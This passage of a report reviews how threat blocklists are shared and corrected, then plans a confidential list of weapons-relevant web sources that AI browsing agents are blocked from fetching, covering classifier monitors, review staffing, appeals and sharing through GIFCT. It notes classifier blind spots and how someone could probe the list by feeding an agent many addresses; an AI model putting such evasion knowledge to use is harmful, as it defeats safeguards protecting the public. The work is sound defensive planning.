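| Feeds by network, country or domain ending | Active and inactive addresses | Users may download them every 10 minutes | No |

Leaving the million most popular domains off the list prevents it from blocking a whole file-sharing service because of one harmful file. But anyone who relies on the domain list alone can still reach that file, so they would also need a filter that checks full addresses.

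abuse.ch's *URLhaus Feeds* warns users not to block anything on the basis of the feeds by network, country or domain ending. These are for the organisations that can deal with the malware at its source. A hosting company can look up the addresses on its own network, for example, and a registry can look up those under its own ending.

Spamhaus also sells URLhaus data through *abuse.ch Real-Time Feeds*, a subscription whose price depends on how the customer uses the data. Public downloads are still available, but only subscribers receive every signal. Volunteers therefore supply part of a commercial product. The income may help keep the free service running, though some volunteers may be less willing to work for a paid one.

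### What the Covid-19 volunteers added

In March 2020, Joshua Saxe, chief scientist at the security company Sophos, started the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition to fight scams that exploited the pandemic. It grew to about 4,000 volunteers, according to TechTarget. Anyone could join its chat channel, but the coalition vetted people before they took an active part. Its blocklist came to include more than 26,000 web addresses, domains and host names.

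Dozens of security companies donated data. Krebs on Security (2020) reported that the coalition ran more than 100 million items a day through products from about 70 companies. An item went onto the blocklist if at least ten products flagged it, while volunteers checked items flagged by five to nine products by hand before listing them.

Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022) studied the coalition in *Helping hands* to find out whether collaboration on this scale improves coverage. They found that the coalition mostly collected data the security industry already had. Domains submitted by members often didn't reach the blocklist because too few VirusTotal scanners had flagged them. This threshold worked against the main reason for having volunteers, since scanners are least likely to flag the newest domains.

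The rule kept false positives low, but it also meant that little of the list related to its subject, Covid-19. *Helping hands* found that only 1.4 to 3.6 per cent did. Most of the rest was ordinary abuse, such as phishing, that other services already dealt with.

The Covid-19 part of the list was small but overlapped least with other abuse-detection systems. *Helping hands* reports that those systems already knew 58.4 per cent of all the listed domains when the coalition added them, but only 25.1 per cent of the Covid-19 domains. If the list had 26,000 entries, about 360 to 940 of them concerned Covid-19, and 270 to 700 of those were new to the other systems. The coalition's rule required at least five products to flag a domain, so the new domains had already been detected, but the blocklists and services that the researchers checked had probably not yet added them. The result supports sharing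 on a narrow subject that general lists neglect, but it covers only a few hundred domains.

*covid19 related*, a public collection of data for people who respond to security incidents, dropped the coalition's list because of false positives, even though their rate was low.

The coalition's leaders meant it to be temporary. In APNIC's *Cooperating and defending against COVID-19 scammers* (2020), Nick Espinosa, one of its leaders, said it would continue for as long as Covid-19 was a cyber threat and would then be happy to give its feeds to an existing body such as the Cyber Threat Alliance. Sophos' *Lessons learned from building a 4000 member cybersecurity volunteer organization* (2020) explains that the coalition narrowed its work to suit volunteers' limited time. It published the blocklist and a weekly advisory but didn't make police takedowns a focus, because those demand more commitment.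 A list that has to stay accurate for years would need people who can commit for much longer.

### Who checks entries and who corrects them

Besides open communities, organisations can share through paid feeds and closed exchanges. In a closed exchange, approved members share reports with each other. APWG runs one for phishing. The Global Signal Exchange, which Google and two partners launched in 2024, does similar work for scams.

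| | Open community | Paid feed | Closed exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who verifies an entry | The operator, under published rules | The provider, often by secret methods | Mostly the member that submits it and each member that uses it |
| Who is liable for a wrong entry | Usually the user, if the terms exclude liability | Depends on the contract | Depends on the membership agreement |
| How a correction reaches users | The next download or a removal message | The provider's next update | The submitter withdraws the entry and members delete their copies |
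| What discourages free riding | Public credit, and charges for some uses | The price and a ban on passing data on | Control over who can join, and sometimes a duty to contribute |

Paid feeds are hard to judge because providers keep their methods secret. A security manager at a bank told Bouwman and colleagues that his team had tested four providers by asking each about an attacker the team had already observed. Two providers answered correctly, one was wrong and one knew nothing. The bank chose the two that were right after a few more tests of this kind. Any operator with its own confirmed cases can do the same before buying. Most of the 14 customers interviewed didn't measure their feeds this way. They valued small feeds with few false alarms, because their analysts had little time, and worried less about what those feeds missed.

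Members of a closed exchange can share findings quickly. A manager at an oil and gas company said that his firm often heard about threats from others in the industry before its paid providers reported them. But members may not be able to verify what they receive. Li and colleagues looked up 80,000 of the file hashes on Facebook ThreatExchange in VirusTotal. About half were there, but no scanner had flagged them. The researchers suggest that the files may have targeted Facebook users in particular, for example as harmful browser extensions, but another member can't easily tell such a discovery from a mistake.

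Users of free lists normally accept the risk of errors. *covid19 related*, for example, provides its data for use at the user's own risk. This leaves the owner of a wrongly blocked site in a difficult position, because the organisation that made the mistake may not run any of the filters blocking the site.

Corrections also take longer to reach users each time another organisation copies a list. If URLhaus removes a wrong entry, a subscriber to its real-time feed can delete it almost immediately. A blocklist rebuilt from URLhaus twice a day may keep the entry for up to 12 hours, and its users will keep it until their own next update. An entry pasted into a private list without a note of its source may stay there for years. URLhaus gives every entry a number and repeats it in the removal message, so a recipient who stores the number can find and delete the right entry.

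Copying can also make a mistake look like a confirmed fact. Li and colleagues found that 93 per cent of the addresses in one feed of sources of password attacks also appeared in a larger feed, and they could not rule out copying. If three lists contain the same error from one organisation, an operator that blocks any domain that appears on three lists will repeat it. The operator should count original sources instead of lists, which is possible only if each list names its sources.

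Free riding is a problem because a blocklist entry protects a thousand organisations as well as it protects one. Each organisation can save money by using the others' entries and contributing none. An exchange can require its members to contribute, but some may then submit poor reports just to keep their access. abuse.ch instead gives contributors public credit. URLhaus displays the submitter's name unless they object, and on ThreatFox, a related project, users can reward one another's reports with credits. The Covid-19 coalition had a different problem. Its members did submit domains, but its rule kept many of those domains off the list.

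### Formats and handling labels

Organisations can exchange entries automatically if they use a common format. STIX is a standard machine-readable format for describing threats. MISP is free software for storing and exchanging such descriptions, and it groups related entries into "events". URLhaus publishes its data as MISP events daily at midnight, which is frequent enough for keeping records but too slow for blocking most malware sites.

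Li and colleagues note that these standards mostly specify the format of the data, not its meaning. One organisation may use "malicious" for a phishing page and another for an empty parked domain. Extra fields help recipients decide what to do with an entry. During the pandemic, botvrij.eu built a blocklist from a MISP server and included a score that fell as an entry got older. It also offered a shorter version with only the entries that were unlikely to be false positives.

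The Traffic Light Protocol is a set of labels that tell recipients how far they may pass information on:

- **Red:** only the people who received it directly
- **Amber:** their organisation and its clients, if they need to know
- **Green:** the wider community, but not the public
- **Clear:** anyone

The labels are an agreement and don't stop anyone from copying a file. They can also conflict with blocking. If a company adds a domain labelled red to a DNS blocklist that outsiders can query, anyone who guesses the domain can find out that it is listed.

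### Sharing hashes instead of addresses

Organisations can compare lists without exchanging readable addresses by hashing every entry and looking for hashes that appear on both lists. Someone who opens a hashed list by accident sees only strings of letters and digits, so they can't read it as a directory of harmful sites.

Someone can still work out the entries by hashing known domain names and looking for matches. An ordinary computer can compute a million hashes a second, so testing 300 million names takes five minutes.

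A keyed hash is safer because computing it requires a secret key that only the partners have. Someone who steals the list without the key can't test guesses against it, but a dishonest partner can, since every partner needs the key. Private set intersection lets two organisations find the entries they have in common without receiving the rest of each other's lists in a form they can test. A partner could still fill its own list with guesses and see which ones match, so the organisations should limit how many entries each may compare.

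Hashed lists are also harder to use. Both organisations have to put every address into the same standard form before hashing it. The recipient can't read the addresses on the list, so it can't open the pages to check them in advance. It has to either trust the sender or wait until a user or agent requests a matching page. Its software then has the readable address, so it can block the page and send the address to a reviewer.

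The organisations can also share hashes of documents, which would let a fetch tool recognise exact copies on other sites. Document hashes reveal much less than address hashes, because nobody can test a guess without having the whole document.

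## Cadence, staffing and sharing for a list of weapons-relevant sources

AI companies already block their browsing agents from some websites. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI stops its agent from opening certain sites associated with harmful or illicit activities that its usage policies prohibit. In August 2025, Anthropic blocked Claude from sites in high-risk categories such as financial services, adult content and pirated content. According to a later help page for Claude in Chrome, Anthropic still blocks adult sites and known sources of pirated content, but lets Claude open financial sites with the user's permission. The company says it has probably missed some sites and asks users to report them.

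OpenAI's wording could cover weapons-relevant sites, while Anthropic's examples don't include them. Neither company says how many sites it blocks or how often it updates its list, so anyone planning a weapons-relevant list has to estimate both.

As well as blocking sites, OpenAI uses two models to check users' messages, the agent's calls to external tools and its final answers. A fast classifier first flags text about biology, and a slower reasoning model then assesses whether the flagged text would help someone build a biological weapon. If the tool calls include the text of fetched pages, these checks could catch a harmful page that isn't on any blocklist.

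In OpenAI's tests, the first model caught 96 per cent of biology-related text. The second caught 84 per cent of the harmful examples in a deliberately difficult set, and about a third of its flags were wrong. Blocklists and models work best together, because a blocklist stops a known page every time but can't recognise a new one.

### How often the sources are likely to move

Nobody appears to have measured how long weapons-relevant sources stay at one address. The closest evidence is about websites run by terrorists and violent extremists, which mostly carry propaganda. Tech Against Terrorism, a partnership that the United Nations helped start, tracks these sites and reports them to their hosting companies. Applying its findings to technical documents is an inference.

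Tech Against Terrorism's *The Threat of Terrorist and Violent Extremist-Operated Websites* (2022) identified 198 domains. Some had stayed up for years without interruption, while others went offline and reappeared days or weeks later under a new ending. One archive changed its domain at least 25 times in a year, or about every two weeks. A translation site moved at least four times in roughly six months, changing only the ending of its domain each time.

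The researchers could not determine who had disrupted these sites. They thought the owners were unlikely to have moved voluntarily, because frequent moves make a site harder for its supporters to find. This fits the earlier argument that a site for human readers has to leave some trail to its new address.

How often sites move probably depends on how hard someone tries to remove them. In 2021 Tech Against Terrorism reported 16 sites to registrars, which removed 15. That success rate may be unusual, since fewer than half of the sites originally flagged in a German and British police operation that year were taken down. Tech Against Terrorism's *Responding to Terrorist Operated Websites* (2022) reported that many sites had been online undisrupted for several years as of mid-2022. There may be even less pressure to remove a technical document from a university server, because the document may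 be legal and the host respectable.

These counts are a weak basis for estimating an average lifetime. Tech Against Terrorism describes its total as both 198 websites and 198 unique domains, so a site that moved 25 times might account for many of the 198. The 33 sites that the researchers sampled for detailed study were also all live at the time, and a sample of live sites over-represents long-lived ones.

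Tech Against Terrorism runs an alert scheme for copies on file-sharing, social media and archiving services. Its analysts and software find a page, and an analyst verifies that a designated terrorist group produced it. The system then stores a hash, emails the hosting company and keeps checking whether the page is still online. Tech Against Terrorism's *Terrorist Content Analytics Platform Transparency Report* covers 10,174 alerts in the year to November 2022, of which 82 per cent were for pages that were offline when the organisation compiled its figures. Archiving services had removed only 47 per cent of the pages reported to them.

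Two later campaigns had similar results. In Tech Against Terrorism's *Beyond 10,000 URLs*, which covers a month in late 2025, 26.3 per cent of the reported addresses were still online at the time of writing. Europol sent companies about 17,000 links in March 2026, and 77 per cent of the content was gone when The Brussels Times published *Europol flags 17,000 terrorist propaganda links in largest audio crackdown* (2026). None of these figures shows how long a copy stays online, because the time between the report and the check varied. They do suggest that many copies disappear after being reported, while roughly a quarter stay up for longer. Unreported copies may last longer still.

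The table turns this evidence into planning assumptions and applies the earlier exponential model to them.

| Type of source | Assumed average time at one address | Longest delay that misses 5% of exposure | Exposure missed with an 11-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document on a stable host | 2 years | 37 days | 1.5% |
| Site that returns under new names | 2 weeks | 17 hours | 54% |
| Short-lived copy | 2 days | 2.5 hours | 99.6% |

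The two-week figure comes from the fastest-moving site in the 2022 research, so it is close to a worst case. The other two averages are guesses. An operator should replace all three with measurements from its own list.

### Why delivery matters less than discovery

Unlike a browser maker, an agent service can check a list on its own servers, so a new entry can take effect within seconds. If the operator takes ten days to find a page and one day to review it, replacing hourly list downloads with live checks would save half an hour on average, while finding pages twice as fast would save five days.

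A service loses this advantage when it doesn't control the fetch. A developer may connect a model to another company's search tool, or a user may run an agent on their own computer. Code that the agent writes can also download pages. At launch, OpenAI limited its agent's command-line tool to requests for images and certain datasets, which blocked most such downloads. A service that can't impose similar limits still has to send the list to someone else's software, which causes delays and risks exposing the list.

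### How a new site reaches an agent

Phishers send victims a link as soon as a site is ready, but an agent usually starts with a search, which returns only pages the search engine has indexed. Google tells site owners in its *Page indexing report* that it can take a week or so to start crawling and indexing a new page or site. The operator of a list of weapons-relevant sources therefore usually has more time to add a new site than a team that blocks phishing sites.

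The delay may often be longer. In IndexCheckr's *Google Indexing Study*, pages took an average of 27.4 days to enter Google's index. Only 14 per cent of the pages in its timing data entered within a week, and about 65 per cent within 30 days. The company started counting when customers began to track a page, so some pages had been online longer than the count shows. But its customers may track pages that have trouble getting indexed, which would make the average too high for the web as a whole. According to Search Engine Journal, Google had not indexed 61.94 per cent of the pages in the study at all.

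If these delays are typical, a site that changes its domain every two weeks would often move again before Google indexed its new address. A one-day hold on new domains would do little, because it would usually end before an agent could find the site through search.

But the people most interested in a weapons-relevant source may not need search. Bradley and Shadnia (2022), in *Examining Online Migration to Terrorist and Violent Extremist-Owned Domains*, found that visitors to extremist sites tend to know the domain already or to be looking for such material. A user who knows the address can give it to an agent on the site's first day. Bradley and Shadnia also describe a page that its users could update, with more than 150 links to extremist accounts and channels. An agent that opened a page like that would get new addresses without waiting for a search engine.

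Average index times are also a poor guide to new pages on established sites, which a search engine may visit more often. The operator can measure how much search matters by recording whether each blocked address came from a search result, a link or the user. If users supply most of the addresses, the search delay offers little protection, and the operator needs to look for new addresses where those users find them.

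### Finding sources through the agents' own fetches

An operator doesn't need to list every weapons-relevant page on the web, only those that its agents may open. The agents' own fetches are therefore a useful source of candidates. The process could work as follows:

1. The fetch tool checks the address against the list and downloads the page only if the address is allowed.
2. A classifier reads the text before the agent's model receives it.
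3. If the classifier flags the text, the tool withholds it, blocks the address temporarily and sends it to a reviewer.
4. The reviewer turns the temporary block into a list entry or removes it.

Once the classifier catches a harmful page, the list blocks all later visits to it. Suppose agents try to open the same harmful page ten times, and the classifier has an 84 per cent chance of catching it each time. Without a list, an average of 1.6 visits would get through. With a list, the average would fall to about 0.2, because only visits before the first catch would get through.

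That calculation assumes that each attempt is an independent chance to catch the page, but a classifier that reads the same text ten times may make the same mistake ten times. A list that takes all its entries from the classifier will never include the pages it consistently misses. Some candidates therefore need to come from elsewhere, such as analysts' own searches, other organisations or pages linked to a known source.

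False alarms are a bigger practical problem. Suppose agents open 10 million pages a day, 100 of which are weapons-relevant. If the classifier catches 84 of those but flags one harmless page in 10,000, reviewers receive about 1,000 harmless pages a day. For most flagged pages to be weapons-relevant, the classifier would have to flag fewer than about one in 120,000 harmless pages. OpenAI's published precision doesn't show whether its monitor could achieve that rate, because harmful examples were much more common in the test than they would be in ordinary browsing.

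The operator can reduce the work by reviewing each page once, however many agents open it, and keeping a record of cleared pages. It can also review the highest-scoring pages first. The record needs to include a hash of each cleared page to reveal later changes, because someone could replace harmless text with something dangerous at the same address.

Reviewing fetches also raises a privacy problem, because an address may lead to a user's private document. Some addresses contain a token that lets anyone with the link open a password-protected page, and Tech Against Terrorism found supporters of one terrorist group sharing such links. The operator could send reviewers only addresses that an independent crawler has found on the public web. Reviewers would then miss password-protected archives, so the classifier would have to keep blocking those without their help.

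### A schedule for each type of source

The following schedule is a starting point based on the assumed lifetimes above.

| Type of source | Automatic checks | Review by a person | If the address stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document on a stable host | Weekly, to see whether the file or the domain's registration has changed | Monthly | Keep the entry and search for the text elsewhere each month |
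| Site that returns under new names | Every six hours | Monthly, and after any major change | Search daily for a successor for 90 days |
| Short-lived copy | Daily | Monthly while it stays up | Remove the address after 30 days but keep the document's hash |

Software can look for returning sites by trying the old name under other domain endings every day. This would probably have found the translation site after each of its moves. It would have missed some of the archive's moves, because the archive changed its name as well as its ending. To find those, the operator would need the redirects, announcements and other clues described earlier.

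A daily search would find a new address an average of 12 hours after it appeared, if it found it at all. That leaves about five hours of the 17-hour limit for review, so reviewers need to check successors to listed sites first.

The limit for short-lived copies is 2.5 hours, too short for a small team to review every copy, so the operator has to rely mainly on the fetch tool to recognise text from listed documents.

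Automatic checks make mistakes too. During the year covered by its transparency report, Tech Against Terrorism received 36 disputes from companies, all apparently because its software had recorded a page's status wrongly. Its staff corrected 35 of the records. That number is small compared with 10,174 alerts, but it includes only errors that companies noticed and disputed. For a blocklist, wrongly recording a page as gone is the worse error, because the operator could then remove a valid entry.

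### How many analysts the list needs

If the list has 2,000 entries and an analyst spends three minutes re-checking each one every month, that is about 67 re-checks, or 200 minutes of work, a day. If 30 candidates also arrive each day and two reviewers each spend 15 minutes on every candidate, that adds 900 minutes. The total is 1,100 minutes, or 18.3 hours, of work a day.

If each analyst has six productive hours a day, the operator needs 3.1 analysts on duty each day. To cover weekends with people who work five days a week, it needs 4.3 on staff, before allowing for holidays and illness. All these inputs are assumptions, and the next table shows how the number of staff needed changes with each.

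| Change to the example | Hours of work a day | Analysts on duty | Staff with weekend cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| 10 candidates a day instead of 30 | 8.3 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 60 candidates a day | 33.3 | 5.6 | 7.8 |
| 30 minutes per candidate instead of 15 | 33.3 | 5.6 | 7.8 |
| Second reviewer only for the 15% of candidates proposed for listing | 12.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 10,000 entries instead of 2,000 | 31.7 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
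| Re-checks every three months | 16.1 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| 200 of the entries re-checked by hand every day | 28.0 | 4.7 | 6.5 |
| Five productive hours per analyst instead of six | 18.3 | 3.7 | 5.1 |

Staffing depends mostly on the number of candidates and the time each one takes. Re-checking less often saves only half a post, while re-checking just 200 fast-moving sites daily would add more than two, so software should do the frequent checks and alert an analyst only when something has changed.

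Thirty candidates a day could be far too few. For *Beyond 10,000 URLs*, a team that Tech Against Terrorism describes as small found about 333 addresses a day, mainly with keyword searches. If a weapons-relevant list received that many candidates and the team handled each as in the example, it would need 28 analysts on duty and 40 on staff. Terrorist propaganda is probably both more common and quicker to recognise than hazardous technical text, so these staffing figures are more a warning than a forecast. Still, the length of the queue may depend mainly on how hard the team searches for candidates.

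The list also grows, by about 1,640 entries a year if reviewers accept 15 per cent of candidates. Without removals, monthly re-checks would take six hours a day after a year, up from just over three, and the team would need 4.9 people.

Rounding 3.1 analysts down to three would cause a backlog from the start. The team would fall 20 minutes behind each day, or two thirds of a candidate review, leaving about 240 candidates waiting after a year. Candidates also arrive unevenly, so four analysts on duty, or 5.6 on staff, would be safer in this example.

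### Specialists, appeals and exceptions

Analysts can judge clear cases with a written standard, but some documents need a specialist. For biology, a starting point is OpenAI's distinction between help with building weapons, high-risk research that has legitimate uses, and general science. OpenAI had biology experts label the examples used to test its reasoning model. A list that also covers chemical, nuclear and explosive weapons would need experts in each field.

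If three of the 30 daily candidates each go to a specialist for 45 minutes, the total is just over two hours a day, so part-time specialists might be enough. The difficulty is having the right one available, since a chemist can't settle a question about viruses. The operator could keep the page blocked while a case waits, but should set a time limit so that the block on an uncertain case doesn't become permanent through neglect.

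Human review also protects sites that discuss weapons for good reasons. Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, has a staff member assess every report of terrorist content from official referral units. Its *IRU Reports* explains that this is partly to avoid removing news and academic sites that discuss terrorism. A blocklist for agents could similarly block arms-control research, safety guidance or history by mistake.

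Site ownership is a poor basis for these judgements. Bradley and Shadnia found that suspected extremist owners almost always hide their registration details, and that some present their sites as independent news outlets. Reviewers of weapons-relevant pages can judge the text itself, because a dangerous procedure is equally dangerous on a respectable site.

Owners of blocked sites may never learn about a confidential list, so the first person to notice a mistake will often be the agent's user. When the fetch tool refuses a page, it should display a message that a safety list blocked the page and offer a way to object. A reviewer who didn't make the original decision can then recheck the page. Tech Against Terrorism answers companies' disputes within seven working days, which would be a reasonable target.

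Someone could use such messages to find out what is on the list by giving an agent hundreds of addresses and noting which ones it refused. Hiding the reason for a refusal would make that harder, but it would also hide mistakes from the people best placed to report them. Limiting how many blocked addresses an account can try is probably a better compromise, as long as the operator also looks for people who spread their attempts over several accounts.

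Some researchers need the blocked material. In 2025 OpenAI was building a programme to give vetted customers in fields such as biodefence more detailed answers about high-risk biology, while still refusing help with weapons. A blocklist could support similar exceptions if each entry recorded why reviewers had added it. A vaccine laboratory's agent could then open high-risk research papers while instructions for an attack stayed blocked.

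### Sharing within a closed group

The list has to stay confidential, so operators could share it only within a closed group. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) already runs such a group for terrorist content. According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026), it had 39 members at the end of 2025, including Anthropic, which joined that year. Anthropic isn't among the companies named as using GIFCT's hash database or preparing to use it.

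The database holds about 2.4 million hashes of some 408,000 distinct images, videos and documents. Only members that have signed an information-sharing agreement can use it. Each company looks for matches and decides what to do under its own rules, so a hash added by one company triggers no automatic action on the others' services.

This arrangement would suit a weapons-relevant list because members may draw the line between research and weapons in different places. A member could block a matching page temporarily until its own reviewer decides. But the database contains only about 200 distinct text documents, so it offers little experience with text, which would make up most of a weapons-relevant list. It also doesn't yet solve the problem of sharing addresses, which GIFCT planned to work on in 2026.

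Members also have to correct one another's mistakes. Only about 2 per cent of the hashes in GIFCT's database had feedback from other members, and most of that feedback agreed with the original label. That could mean the labels are accurate or that few members check them. Companies sometimes remove hashes because they no longer have the original content, and then nobody can review the decision. A group sharing weapons-relevant sources could avoid this by keeping each reviewer's reasons with the hash, without keeping the hazardous text.

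A recipient also needs a way to examine the page behind a hash. When Tech Against Terrorism planned to share hashes of web addresses, it proposed a lookup function that would let companies see the original content. For a weapons-relevant list, the group sharing it could restrict that function to named reviewers and record every use, but the function would still create a central store worth stealing. Asking the member that added the entry would be safer but slower.

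The entries should be keyed hashes. A small group of agent services with similar standards could probably start with document hashes, which are the hardest to guess, and add addresses once the members trust one another.

### Signs that the list is falling behind

A growing list can still be missing most of what agents open. The operator needs to compare the list with events outside it.

| Measure | How to get it | Warning sign |
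|---|---|---|
| Visits before listing | For each new entry, search recent logs for earlier fetches of the same page | A rising share of visits came before the listing |
| Pages that only the classifier caught | Count harmful pages that the classifier stopped but the list didn't include | The number rises while total browsing stays level |
| Time to find a successor | Record when a listed site closed, when it reappeared and when the operator found it | Agents reach the new site first |
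| Age of the oldest candidate | Check the review queue every morning | A candidate waits longer than its type of source allows |
| Coverage of a secret test set | Have a separate team collect pages that meet the listing standard | The list contains a falling share of them |
| Wrong entries | Have new reviewers judge a random sample of the list | The share that they reject rises |

Visits before listing are the closest measure of actual harm, because they show how often an agent could have read a page before the list blocked it. If agents opened a page 40 times before it was listed and tried to open it 160 times afterwards, the list missed 20 per cent of the visits. The operator should count visits over a fixed period, such as 90 days from the first fetch, or older entries will look better because they have had more time to block visits. This measure needs stored browsing records, so the operator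 has to limit who can search them and how long it keeps them.

The secret test set covers pages that the classifier and the list both miss. If the separate team finds 100 pages and the list contains 80 of them, the list's coverage is roughly 72 to 88 per cent, provided that the team's pages resemble those that agents are likely to open. The team should withhold the pages from the list's reviewers until the test is over, then hand them over quickly, because agents should not be able to open any of them.

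These measures also help the operator decide what to fix. If candidates wait too long, the operator needs more reviewers or better triage. If the queue is short but the list misses much of the secret test set, the money would be better spent on finding sources than on more reviewers.
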